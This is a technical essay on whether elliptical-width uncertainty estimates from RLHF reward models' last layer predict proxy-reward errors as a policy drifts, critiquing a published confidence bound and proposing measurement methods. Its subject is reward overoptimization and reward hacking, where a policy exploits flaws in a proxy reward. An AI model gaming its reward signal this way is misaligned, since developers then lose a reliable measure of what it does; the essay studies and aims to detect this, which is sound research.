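# Do last-layer elliptical widths predict reward model errors as the policy drifts?

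## Reward models, policy drift and the elliptical width

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to train a language model to give responses that people prefer. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers, which gives the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the next action, which here is the response. Developers then ask people to compare pairs of responses and use the comparisons to fit a second network, the reward model, which assigns a scalar score to any prompt and response. Finally, they adjust the policy by reinforcement learning so that its responses score higher. This last stage uses the reward model's score in place of human judgement because having people grade every response would cost too much.

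A reward model fitted to a finite set of comparisons is likely to make more mistakes on responses unlike those in the comparisons. The elliptical width is meant to flag such responses by measuring how far each one lies from the preference data in the reward model's internal representation, and it takes little compute. A large width should mean that the score is less trustworthy. Whether this holds after training has moved the policy away from its starting point is partly a mathematical question but mostly an empirical one.

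### Preference pairs, scores and the linear head

A preference record consists of a prompt x, a response that the annotator chose and a response that the annotator rejected. To get from such records to scores, RLHF borrows the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. It makes the probability of a preference the sigmoid of the score difference:

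P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Equal scores give a preference probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the dataset. This raises the scores of chosen responses and lowers those of rejected ones, most strongly for pairs that the current scores rank in the wrong order.

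Only differences between scores enter these formulas. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt changes no predicted preference, so a raw score has no natural zero, and a "wrong" score has to be defined with care. Experimenters need a gold reward, which they treat as the truth. It usually comes from a larger reward model that also produced the preference labels, and the score from the smaller, learned model is the proxy reward. Before comparing the two, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shifted every reward model so that the SFT policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to unit variance. The reward error is the gap between proxy and gold after a similar normalization, with both on the same scale and measured from the same reference response.

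A reward model is itself a language model in which a single linear layer takes the place of the usual word-predicting output. The network turns the prompt and response into a list of d numbers, the last-layer embedding e(x,y). The reward head, a weight vector φ of the same length, turns that list into a score:

r(x,y) = φᵀ e(x,y)

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) proposed the elliptical width as an uncertainty estimate for RLHF in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. They argue that the embedding deserves more trust than the head, because the embedding comes from pretraining on enormous text corpora and carries over well to new tasks, while the head depends strictly on the preference data. If that is right, most errors on unfamiliar responses come from φ, and one can study the uncertainty of a single weight vector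 instead of billions of parameters. This assumption is far from certain, because preference training normally adjusts the lower layers as well. Also, when the embedding leaves out a feature that people care about, no analysis of φ will reveal the resulting error.

### Drift and overoptimization

The comparisons typically cover responses from the SFT policy, but the policy changes during training. KL divergence is the common measure of this drift. It is the average, over responses drawn from the current policy, of the log of the ratio between the probability that the current policy gives a response and the probability that the SFT policy gives it. This average is zero at the start of training. In the runs of Gao and colleagues with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm), it rose throughout, roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was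 no penalty on it.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse policy drift as a distribution shift. The reward model parameters that fit best on SFT responses generally differ from those that fit best on the current policy's responses. Usually no parameter setting reproduces human preferences exactly, and the mismatch then remains even with unlimited preference data.

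The standard measurements of the damage come from Gao and colleagues. Human labels were too expensive in the quantities they needed, so they let a 6-billion-parameter reward model play the part of the humans. It labelled 100,000 response pairs (a tenth of them held out for validation), and from those labels they trained proxies ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy in two ways: by PPO, and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Gold reward rose at first and later fell. With s for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves followed

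best-of-n: gold reward = s(α − β s)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = s(α − β log s)

where α and β are fitted constants that differ between the two methods and vary smoothly with the size of the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at s = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at s = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Past the peak the proxy reward keeps climbing while the gold reward declines, and this stage is overoptimization. The best-of-n formula passed a real test: the team chose it on data up to n = 1,000 and only afterwards ran n = 60,000.

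Two mechanisms could produce a gap between the proxy and gold reward curves. In the first, the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, so selecting for a high proxy selects partly for noise. Gold reward still rises, but more slowly than the proxy. If the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, it rises half as much. The second mechanism is that responses leave the region covered by the training data, which Gao and colleagues expect to be the main cause of the fall in gold reward. In their example, longer answers were always better in the preference data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length even when extra words no longer help. The elliptical width estimates distance from the training data, so it might detect errors of this second kind, but it would help less with noise on familiar responses.

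Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how peak gold reward depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that achievable gold reward grows as √min(log N, K), where N is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log N) fitted the peak gold reward with an R² of 0.992. Plain log N reached 0.990, so the square root rests more on the theory than on that fit, but growth in proportion to N or √N clearly does not match the results. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, but did not run reinforcement learning. If the rule carries over to reinforcement learning, ten times as many comparisons allow only about 2.3 more nats of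 KL divergence before further optimization stops raising gold reward. Labelling more data is therefore a slow remedy, and a signal that separates reliable scores from unreliable ones during training would be useful.

KL divergence is a poor signal of reward model error. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to reward, which raises KL without changing the proxy or gold score, and that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a lot while adding little KL. KL is also computed without using the reward model.

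### Computing the width

Nor does the score come with a signal of its own. A scalar reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry likelihood provides no uncertainty, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, so anyone who wants one has to add it. The elliptical width adds it after training, from embeddings that the reward model already computes. Zhang and colleagues collect the embeddings of all chosen and rejected responses into a data matrix

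M = λI + Σ e(xᵢ,y) e(xᵢ,y)ᵀ

in which I is the identity matrix, λ is a small positive number that guarantees an inverse, and each term in the sum is a d-by-d table of products of one embedding's coordinates. The width of a new response is then

width(x,y) = √( e(x,y)ᵀ M⁻¹ e(x,y) )

For example, suppose the embeddings are two-dimensional, λ = 1, and the preference data contain 99 responses with embedding (1, 0) and 3 with embedding (0, 1). The sum contributes 99 to the first diagonal entry of M and 3 to the second, so M is diagonal with entries 100 and 4, and its inverse is diagonal with entries 0.01 and 0.25.

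| Embedding of new response | Calculation | Width |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | √(1 × 0.01) | 0.10 |
| (0, 1) | √(1 × 0.25) | 0.50 |
| (1, 1) | √(0.01 + 0.25) | 0.51 |
| (6, 0) | √(36 × 0.01) | 0.60 |

The response along the sparse axis has five times the width of the one along the crowded axis. For an embedding of length 1 along an axis, the squared width is 1 divided by the sum of λ and the amount of data on that axis. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022) uses the same quadratic form to reward a reinforcement-learning agent for reaching unfamiliar states. It shows that with one-hot features (a single 1, all else 0), the matrix holds visit counts and the bonus for a state visited N times is 1/N. Because the width is a square root, halving it takes four times the data, counting λ. Twelve more responses at (0, 1) would raise the entry from 4 to 16 and reduce the width from 0.50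 to 0.25. A unit-length embedding has its largest possible width, 1/√λ, in a direction with no data, so that maximum depends on the experimenter's choice of λ.

Real data matrices are not diagonal, but rotating to the matrix's eigenvectors makes them diagonal, and the same arithmetic then applies along the eigenvectors instead of the original axes. Embeddings of equal width form an ellipse (an ellipsoid in higher dimensions) stretched along the directions with the most data, which is why the width is called elliptical.

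The embedding (6, 0) in the last row of the table points along the direction the dataset covers best, but it has the largest width of the four because it is long. Width can therefore be described as the inverse of the amount of data only when comparing embeddings of similar length. If widths rise during training, the embeddings may be getting longer as much as becoming less familiar.

The widths also depend on which vectors are used to build M. Suppose the two responses in every pair share the same first coordinate. That coordinate cancels in the score difference, so the labels carry no information about the first weight in φ. The matrix above still counts every response, so it gives small widths in that direction. Summing outer products of embedding differences, chosen minus rejected, avoids this. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) builds the same quadratic form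 from the SFT policy's responses instead of the preference data, so it measures distance from the starting policy.

Every version of the elliptical width needs little extra computation and memory. M does not change once the reward model is trained, so it has to be inverted only once, and each response afterwards needs a matrix-vector product of order d². In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models that Zhang and colleagues used, d is 4,096, so the stored inverse holds about 17 million numbers, a trivial amount beside the reward model. A reward ensemble, the main alternative, trains several reward models and uses their disagreement as the uncertainty, so it has to keep all of them in memory and run each one on every response.

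### Bounding, ranking and penalizing

A width is useful as a warning only if it is larger where the reward error is larger, including on the drifted policy's responses. Checking this on held-out preference pairs is not enough, because optimization moves the policy towards outputs that were rare or absent in the original data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment, stresses that good prediction on the original data does not guarantee good prediction on the shifted data. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work from a definition under which a proxy can correlate well with the true reward on the reference policy's outputs and diverge from it arbitrarily elsewhere. Drift also selects for high proxy scores, and therefore for scores that are too high. A relation between width and error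 that holds on a random sample of SFT responses could easily weaken under that selection.

Some of the literature assumes that reward models are uncertain about responses outside their training distribution. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026), for example, describes such responses as ones "the model evaluates with high uncertainty". That paper uses a different uncertainty estimate, and it still has to be shown that the elliptical width is large for these responses.

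Three claims about the width tend to travel together, and each can hold without the others. One is that the width bounds the error. Zhang and colleagues prove an inequality of the form

|gold − proxy| ≤ b × width + constant

which holds with a chosen probability for an infinitely wide network. The factor b is the confidence radius. An inequality like this sets a ceiling and leaves open where under the ceiling the errors fall. Take the responses (1, 0) and (0, 1) from the table, with widths 0.1 and 0.5, let b be 10 and ignore the constant. The ceilings are 1 and 5. Actual errors of 0.9 and 0.2 respect both, and they come in the opposite order to the widths.

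To serve as a warning signal, the width needs to rank errors, which is a separate claim from bounding them. The widths would perfectly rank errors of 2 and 10 on the same two responses, even though both errors would exceed their ceilings. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty-aware reward models, also scores the accuracy of predictions and intervals separately from their calibration, but on preference pairs rather than the output of a drifting policy.

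Another claim is that penalizing the width improves the policy. In its simplest form, the method subtracts a multiple of the width from the proxy reward during reinforcement learning, so that high scores on unfamiliar responses count for less. Developers ultimately want a better final policy, but getting one is weak evidence that the width ranks errors well, because a penalty can help merely by slowing the drift. Gao and colleagues found that a plain KL penalty behaved like early stopping, in that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A width that ranked errors badly might still prevent overoptimization by slowing the drift. A width that ranked errors well could also produce a poor policy if the multiplier were so large that the policy hardly moved.

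In practice, Zhang and colleagues tune the multiplier b², choosing from 1, 5, 10 and 15 the value that keeps the width stable late in training and gives the highest reward on validation prompts. This is sensible engineering, but the penalty is then no longer tied to the radius in their theorem. Hahami and colleagues derive a coefficient instead. If the uncertainty about a reward is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the pessimistic reward is μ − σ²/(2β), where β here is the weight on the KL penalty. They add that the correction is useful only if the variance tracks the model's real uncertainty, so it still matters whether the widths rank the reward model's errors correctly.

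## What the confidence bound proves

Zhang and colleagues prove that the width bounds the reward error in their Theorem 3.1. The proof combines two results on contextual bandits, problems in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with known features and sees the reward of only the option it chose. One result concerns fitting a linear model to yes-or-no outcomes, and the other concerns the last layer of a very wide neural network.

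### From a region of heads to a bound on the error

Let φ̂ be the reward head that training found, and suppose that the true reward has the form

r*(x,y) = φ*ᵀ e(x,y) + ρ(x,y)

Here φ* is the true head, and the remainder ρ is whatever part of the reward a linear function of the embedding misses. The proxy reward is φ̂ᵀ e(x,y), so the error is

r*(x,y) − r̂(x,y) = (φ* − φ̂)ᵀ e(x,y) + ρ(x,y)

Nobody knows φ*, but the labels may confine it. The confidence region is the set of heads φ for which

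√( (φ − φ̂)ᵀ M (φ − φ̂) ) ≤ b

and the proof needs φ* to lie in this set with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number such as 0.05. The set is an ellipsoid centred on φ̂. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where M was diagonal with entries 100 and 4, a radius of b = 2 lets the first weight be wrong by up to 0.2 and the second by up to 1.

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality caps the inner product of two vectors at the product of their lengths. To apply it, insert the square root of M and its inverse:

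(φ* − φ̂)ᵀ e = ( M^½ (φ* − φ̂) )ᵀ ( M^−½ e )

The vector M^½ (φ* − φ̂) has length at most b, because φ* lies in the region, and the length of M^−½ e is the elliptical width. If the remainder never exceeds C in absolute value, then

|r*(x,y) − r̂(x,y)| ≤ b × width(x,y) + C

This is Theorem 3.1, where C appears as "const". The algebra is short and correct. The theorem's usefulness depends on the size of b, on the remainder, and on whether preference labels confine φ* to a region shaped by M.

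### The size of the radius

Zhang and colleagues take the confidence region from Li, Lu and Zhou (2017), in *Provably Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits*. In that setting each observation has a feature vector X, and the expected outcome is μ(Xᵀθ*), where θ* is an unknown weight vector and μ is a known increasing function such as the sigmoid. The fitted weights θ̂ maximize the likelihood of the outcomes. To see how far θ̂ can be from θ*, define

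G(θ) = Σ [ μ(Xᵢᵀθ) − μ(Xᵢᵀθ*) ] Xᵢ

At θ = θ̂ this sum equals Σ εᵢXᵢ, where εᵢ is the random noise in outcome i. The mean value theorem also gives G(θ̂) = F(θ̂ − θ*), where F = Σ μ′(·) XᵢXᵢᵀ and μ′ is the slope of μ. If the slope never falls below some κ > 0, then F is at least κV, where V = Σ XᵢXᵢᵀ. An error in θ̂ must therefore show up in G, and the noise limits how large G can be. With n observations in d dimensions, the resulting radius is

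b = (σ/κ) √( (d/2) log(1 + 2n/d) + log(1/δ) )

where σ measures the noise and is 1/2 for a label that is 0 or 1. The result requires feature vectors of length at most 1 and a smallest eigenvalue of V of at least 1. Zhang and colleagues state the slope condition as κ ≥ 0, but the proof divides by κ², so κ has to be strictly positive, as it is in Li and colleagues.

Zhang and colleagues do not evaluate this formula. With d = 4,096, as in their 7-billion-parameter models, 100,000 comparisons, δ = 0.05 and κ set to the sigmoid's steepest slope of 1/4, b is about 179. They tried values of b² only up to 15, so their b was at most 3.9. The steepest slope gives the smallest b, but it applies to pairs that annotators find equally good. At a 95% preference the slope is 0.045, and using that for κ makes b close to 1,000.

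A radius of 179 makes the bound nearly uninformative. The root-mean-square width over the vectors that make up V is at most √(d/n), or about 0.2, so the bound on the error for a typical training example would be around 36. A difference of 3 on the same scale already means a 95% preference. Real embeddings probably concentrate in far fewer than 4,096 directions, which would allow a smaller radius, but the gap between 179 and 3.9 is large.

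Li and colleagues also prove a sharper bound that removes the √d, with a radius of 3(σ/κ)√log(1/δ), about 10 for the same inputs. It requires the smallest eigenvalue of V to exceed a multiple of d². For d = 4,096 and the most favourable κ, that threshold is about 34 billion. Since feature vectors have length at most 1, reaching it would take at least 140 trillion comparisons. The √d also returns when the bound has to cover many options at once because, as Li and colleagues note, some direction is likely to make the Cauchy-Schwarz step tight as the number of options grows. A policy in training searches over an enormous number of responses, so the looser radius is the relevant one.

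### What the proof assumes about the network

The other ingredient comes from *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2020). Its algorithm computes features with a neural network, measures uncertainty only in the last layer with the same elliptical width, and chooses the option with the highest estimated reward plus a multiple of that width. The paper analyses this algorithm with the neural tangent kernel, a matrix with one entry for every pair of inputs. Each entry records how similarly the network's outputs on the two inputs respond to small weight changes. In networks with very wide layers, this matrix barely changes during training, which makes the network easier to analyse.

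Theorem 3.1 names some of its assumptions, and others appear only in the proof:

- The network is infinitely wide. In Xu and colleagues only the inner layers grow, while the embedding keeps a fixed length d. In a transformer such as LLaMA the embedding is as long as the network is wide, so an infinitely wide transformer would have infinite d, and b grows at least as fast as √d.

- The tangent kernel is positive definite, meaning that no input's response to weight changes is an exact combination of the other inputs' responses. Xu and colleagues call this mild, and for inputs that are all distinct it probably is.

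- The true reward is a linear function of the embedding plus a bounded remainder.

- The lower layers start from random Gaussian weights. Reward models start from a pretrained language model, usually the SFT policy.

- The embeddings do not depend on the labels. The noise argument in Li and colleagues needs each feature vector to be settled before its label arrives. Xu and colleagues respect this, because they compute each round's features with weights from earlier rounds. A reward model normally adjusts its lower layers on the same preferences that train the head, and M then uses the final embeddings.

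Zhang and colleagues defend the width and kernel assumptions by citing earlier work that applied tangent kernels to language models with some success. That is a fair reason to try the method, but little reason to rely on the exact form of the inequality.

The bandit experiments of Xu and colleagues support using last-layer uncertainty for its original purpose, guiding exploration. On three classification datasets turned into bandit problems, with a network 2,000 units wide and 15,000 rounds, their algorithm lost less reward than one that measured uncertainty over all the weights. On one dataset it took 783 seconds, while the other algorithm took 19,028. The experiments multiplied the width by a constant 0.02, although the theorem requires a multiplier that grows with the dimension and the number of rounds. More importantly, a bandit algorithm that overestimates an option tries it, sees the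 real reward and corrects its estimate. In the usual RLHF setup, the reward model stays frozen while the policy trains, so no new label corrects an overestimate.

### The remainder varies between responses

Zhang and colleagues drop the "const" when comparing responses, on the ground that a constant does not affect the comparison. But C is only a cap on the remainder, and the proof gives the remainder itself as

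ρ(x,y) = φ₀ᵀ ∇e(x,y; w₀) (w* − w₀)

where φ₀ and w₀ are the starting weights of the head and the lower layers, w* is a particular setting of the lower layers, and ∇e is the gradient of the embedding with respect to the lower-layer weights. The gradient depends on the prompt and the response, so ρ does too. Dropping C leaves the order of the ceilings unchanged, but it can change the order of the errors. Suppose that two responses have head errors, (φ* − φ̂)ᵀe, of 0.2 and 0.8, and remainders of 1.0 and −0.5. Their total errors are 1.2 and 0.3, so the response with the smaller head error has the larger total error.

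The remainder persists even in an infinitely wide network. In Xu and colleagues' analysis, the gradient grows with the square root of the network's width and the distance from w₀ to w* shrinks at the same rate, so the two cancel. The resulting bound is proportional to d and to a measure of the gap between the true rewards and the network's outputs, so C is large if the network fits the true rewards badly.

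Xu and colleagues prove their version of the linear form only for a finite list of inputs, namely all the options that appear over the rounds. Because the kernel is positive definite and the network has more weights than there are inputs on the list, some weight change can reproduce any set of numbers on those inputs. The proof computes the leftover after the linear part and then solves for the w* that produces it. This would work for any reward function and any φ*, so the formula provides no evidence that the true reward is close to linear in the embedding.

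In a bandit problem, the finite list contains every option the algorithm will encounter, but a reward model used to train a policy has to score responses that did not exist when it was fitted. Extending the list to include them makes the bound on the remainder depend on their true rewards, which are unknown. The theorem therefore does not control how the remainder changes as the policy drifts.

Xu and colleagues handle the remainder in a way that Theorem 3.1 does not use. Their analysis compares two options, so it needs only the difference between two remainders, and they assume that the embedding's gradient changes between inputs by at most a constant times the distance between the inputs. They leave a closer study of this condition to others. It looks hard to satisfy alongside the positive definite kernel, which forces the gradients at different inputs to differ by an amount that grows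 with the square root of the network's width. The constant then has to grow with these differences, which cancels the shrinkage that the argument relies on. This objection follows from their definitions, but they do not discuss it.

The remainder ρ also undermines the confidence region. The labels come from the full reward, including ρ, so if ρ differs between the two responses in a pair, the head partly fits that difference. This biases φ̂ away from φ* by an amount that more data will not remove. The region derived from Li and colleagues accounts only for random label noise, so it keeps shrinking around the biased estimate. Xu and colleagues include a correction in their region for what they describe as bias from representation learning, but Zhang and colleagues do not.

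### Why the bound does not rank errors

Even if we ignore the remainder and assume that φ* lies in the region, the widths don't determine the ranking of errors. Each width describes the worst head in the region, while the actual error comes from one particular head. For the earlier matrix with entries 100 and 4 and radius b = 2, the table gives three ways the fitted head could be wrong, all of which the region allows.

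| Head error φ* − φ̂ | Its size as measured by M | Error on response (1, 0), width 0.1 | Error on response (0, 1), width 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0) | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 2.0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the top row, the response with five times the width has no error. In the middle row, the widths rank the errors correctly, and in the bottom row, the errors are equal. Training produces one head, so only one row applies. The Cauchy-Schwarz bound is exact only when the embedding e is a multiple of M(φ* − φ̂). If (φ* − φ̂)ᵀe is zero, the head error is zero however large the width.

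Some work assumes a link between uncertainty and reward error. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes a reinforcement-learning method that gives less weight to rewards with high uncertainty. Its "Uncertainty–Misspecification Correlation" assumption is that the expected gap between the proxy and true reward is at most f(σₘ, σₕ), where f increases in both arguments. The two uncertainties are the disagreement among several value networks and the spread of human ratings. Neither is an elliptical width, but the assumption has the same logical problem. If no gap ever exceeds 100, then f = 100 + σₘ + σₕ satisfies the assumption without helping to identify which rewards to distrust. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents in grid-world tasks. This figure measures the trained agents' behavior, which a useful filter could improve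 even if uncertainty and error were only loosely related.

Classical likelihood theory, which Li and colleagues review, gives a better argument than the inequality for a correlation between widths and errors. In large samples, θ̂ − θ* is approximately normal, with covariance equal to the inverse of Σ μ′(Xᵢᵀθ*) XᵢXᵢᵀ. If label noise is the only source of error, the error on a feature vector x is then approximately normal with mean zero, and its standard deviation has the same form as the elliptical width, except that each observation is weighted by μ′. Averaged over many possible sets of labels, errors are therefore larger where widths are larger.

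Even this argument, which covers only label noise, implies a modest correlation for individual responses. If every error were an independent normal draw with a standard deviation exactly proportional to the width, and the widths varied by 30% around their mean, the correlation between width and absolute error would be 0.36. It would not be higher because a response with a large width often has a small error by chance. The correlation would rise to 0.68 if the standard deviation of the widths equalled their mean. Errors from a single head are not independent, so the correlation for a particular reward model could be higher or lower than these figures.

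### Single responses or differences within pairs

The likelihood argument works only if the matrix contains the vectors that the labels depend on. In the Bradley-Terry model those are the differences within pairs, z = e(x, chosen) − e(x, rejected), and the corresponding matrix is

D = λI + Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ

The theoretical RLHF papers *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023), by Zhu, Jiao and Jordan, and *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Xiong, Dong and colleagues, both use difference-based matrices of this type. The second treats RLHF as a bandit problem with a KL penalty and gives pessimistic algorithms for fixed datasets. Zhang and colleagues cite both papers but build M from the outer products of single responses. The comparison below is derived from these definitions, and Zhang and colleagues do not report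 it.

Let a be the average of the two embeddings in a pair. Then the chosen embedding is a + z/2, the rejected one is a − z/2, and the sum of their outer products is

2aaᵀ + ½zzᵀ

So M contains half the information in D plus twice the outer products of the pair averages. These outer products shrink the widths in directions that no annotator's choice has tested.

Suppose there are 100 pairs, each with embeddings (3, 0.5) and (3, −0.5), and λ = 1. The first coordinate might be length, which is the same for both responses in every pair. The single-response matrix M has diagonal entries 1 + 200 × 9 = 1,801 and 1 + 200 × 0.25 = 51, and the off-diagonal terms cancel. Every difference is (0, 1) or (0, −1), so D has diagonal entries 1 and 101. We can then compare a policy response whose embedding differs from a reference response's by (3, 0) with one whose embedding differs by (0, 1).

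| Embedding difference | Width from M (single responses) | Width from D (differences) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), never compared by annotators | √(9/1801) ≈ 0.07 | √(9/1) = 3 |
| (0, 1), compared 100 times | √(1/51) ≈ 0.14 | √(1/101) ≈ 0.10 |

The untested direction has half the width of the tested one under the matrix M and thirty times the width under D. The data contribute nothing to the entry with value 3, so that value comes entirely from λ.

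The example breaks the confidence region in Theorem 3.1. For a preference pair, the two probabilities sum to one, so the function G in the proof reduces to

G(φ) = Σ [ σ(φᵀzᵢ) − σ(φ*ᵀzᵢ) ] zᵢ

and the matrix F that links G to the error in the head is Σ σ′(·) zᵢzᵢᵀ. Li and colleagues need F to be at least κ times the matrix that defines the region. That holds for the sum of the zᵢzᵢᵀ. It fails for M, because in the example the top-left entry of F is 0 while that of κM is 1,801κ. Suppose that the fitted head has the first weight wrong by 1 and the second weight exactly right. Then G is zero, and the inequality that Zhang and colleagues take over from Li and colleagues would imply that the head has no error. Measured by M, the head error is √1801, or about 42.

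Increasing the radius to the value given by the formula for b would not make the bound hold. In two dimensions, with κ at its maximum, that value is about 5.5 for 100 comparisons and about 7 for 10,000. Covering an error of 1 in the untested weight takes a radius of √(1 + 18n) for n pairs, which is about 42 for 100 pairs and 424 for 10,000. More preference data of the same kind would shrink the single-response width and make the bound more wrong.

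Using M instead of D mostly makes widths too small. Since M is at least half of D, a width computed from M can never exceed √2 times the width from D for the same vector, but it can be smaller by any factor. For a warning signal, a width that is too small is worse than one that is too large because it hides uncertainty. The same problem affects AdvPO, the policy-training method that Zhang and colleagues build on the region. AdvPO subtracts the average embedding of a set of reference responses from the average embedding of the policy's responses, then penalizes the policy by b times the width of the result. It correctly uses a difference vector but still computes the width from M. If the two averages differed by (3, 0), the penalty would be 0.07b, whereas D would give 3b.

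Measuring from a reference response is also necessary because preferences do not fix the zero point of the rewards for a prompt. Any bound on the error of a single response must therefore include an unknown shift in its radius or remainder. The shift cancels when we subtract the errors on two responses to the same prompt, and D bounds the head's part of this difference if the other assumptions hold.

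Real preference data will be less extreme than the example. Paired responses usually differ a little in almost every respect, so D should have some data in most directions. Still, two responses to the same prompt share a topic and often a length and format, so the averages probably dominate M. The size of the effect in an actual reward model is easy to check, because D takes no more computation than M and needs only the same embeddings, plus one reference response per prompt during policy training. If widths from D and M rank a drifted policy's responses in nearly the same order, the theoretical flaw matters little in practice. Otherwise, the width from M could miss the errors that preference data are least able to prevent.

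## How to measure whether widths track errors

Two experimenters could measure how well the width ranks a drifted policy's errors on the same training run and get opposite answers. They might define the error differently or sample different responses. One might correlate average width with average error across checkpoints (saved copies of the policy at successive training steps), while the other correlates width with error across single responses.

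### Putting the two rewards on one scale

The proxy and gold models are trained separately, so their scores differ in both zero point and units. Gao and colleagues aligned the zero points by centring both models' scores on the SFT policy. They also had to correct the units, because their training labels recorded only which response the gold model scored higher, not by how much. After training, they rescaled the proxy's scores by the constant that best reproduced the gold model's preference probabilities on validation pairs. Hahami and colleagues describe the same weakness in Bradley-Terry training generally, where preferences of 51% and 99% become the same label.

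Centring removes one constant per reward model, but preferences leave the zero point free for every prompt. Measuring both rewards from a reference response y₀ to the same prompt fixes it:

error(x,y) = ( c [ r̂(x,y) − r̂(x,y₀) ] − [ r*(x,y) − r*(x,y₀) ] ) / s

Here r̂ is the proxy reward, r* is the gold reward, c is the scale correction for the proxy, and s is the standard deviation of the gold reward over SFT responses. An error of +1 means the proxy overrates the response, relative to the reference, by one standard deviation of gold reward.

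An example with c = s = 1 shows why the reference response matters. On prompt A, the proxy scores the policy's response 7 and the reference 6, while the gold model scores them 2 and 1. On prompt B, the proxy scores them 1 and −1, and the gold model scores both 0. The raw gap between proxy and gold on the policy's response is 5 on A and 1 on B, but the errors relative to the reference are 0 and 2. Ranking responses by the raw gap would therefore wrongly put A's error above B's.

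Both constants should come from SFT responses and stay fixed for the whole run. Refitting c at each checkpoint would shrink an inflated proxy back towards the gold reward and hide part of the error under study. A single reference response adds its own error to every comparison on its prompt, so averaging several SFT responses is better. Since the proxy is linear in the embedding, the matching width is computed on the difference between e(x,y) and the references' average embedding.

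The width has to be measured from the same reference as the error. In *RewardUQ*, the Bayesian linear head builds its matrix from embedding differences but evaluates the width at a single embedding. With the earlier difference matrix D, whose diagonal entries were 1 and 101, the responses (3, 0.5) and (3, −0.5) each have a width of 3.0, while the difference between them has a width of 0.10. Annotators compared responses with this difference 100 times, but the single-response widths make the comparison look very uncertain.

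For some training algorithms, the natural reference is a group average. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces each one according to its advantage, which is its score minus the group's mean. An appendix to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives the width of a response's embedding measured from the group mean and uses it to compute the probability that the advantage has the wrong sign. For an advantage of 0.5, that probability is about 2% if the standard deviation is 0.25 and 31% if it is 1. Among responses with a predicted 31% chance, the advantage computed from a gold reward should have the opposite sign about 31% of the time.

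### Signed and absolute error

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues bounds the absolute error, but overoptimization comes from overestimates. The width does not indicate the sign of the error, because an embedding difference and its negative have the same width while the head's errors on them are opposite. If widths correlate with signed errors in a drifted policy, it is because optimization has favoured responses that the proxy overrates.

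There is some evidence that errors tend to be positive on unfamiliar inputs. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) covers models that score a partial solution by its probability of leading to a correct answer. When the success probabilities came from a weak policy's attempts, the prediction errors were positive on average, and more so on an unfamiliar set of visual maths problems. An error in a success probability differs from an error in a preference score, so this is little more than a reason to record the sign of each error.

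The choice between signed and absolute error matters more after averaging. The gap between mean proxy reward and mean gold reward at a checkpoint is a signed average, so errors of +2 and −2 cancel to zero even though their mean absolute error is 2. The theorem bounds absolute error, so plotting average width against this gap does not test it. It makes sense to report the absolute error, to test the bound, and the overestimates separately. Studies that replace the gold reward with a judge's label of "hacked" measure only something like the overestimates.

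### Where the drifted responses come from

The most direct test uses responses sampled from checkpoints of the training run, since these are the responses the width is supposed to flag. The checkpoints should fall on both sides of the peak in gold reward, because a width that tracks errors only before the peak, while proxy and gold reward still rise together, would not warn of overoptimization.

The main test should use a run without a width penalty. A penalty holds the widths down, which leaves less variation to correlate with errors, and it pushes the policy towards errors where the width is small. How the width behaves under a penalty is also worth measuring, but separately.

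Best-of-n sampling takes less compute. Its KL divergence from the SFT policy is log n − (n−1)/n, or about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. All the responses come from the SFT policy, so only the strength of the proxy's selection changes with n. Gao and colleagues also reused each pool of samples to estimate the proxy and gold scores at every smaller n, in effect weighting each response by the chance that it would have the highest proxy score in a random subset of size n. The same weights would give the average width at each n without new samples.

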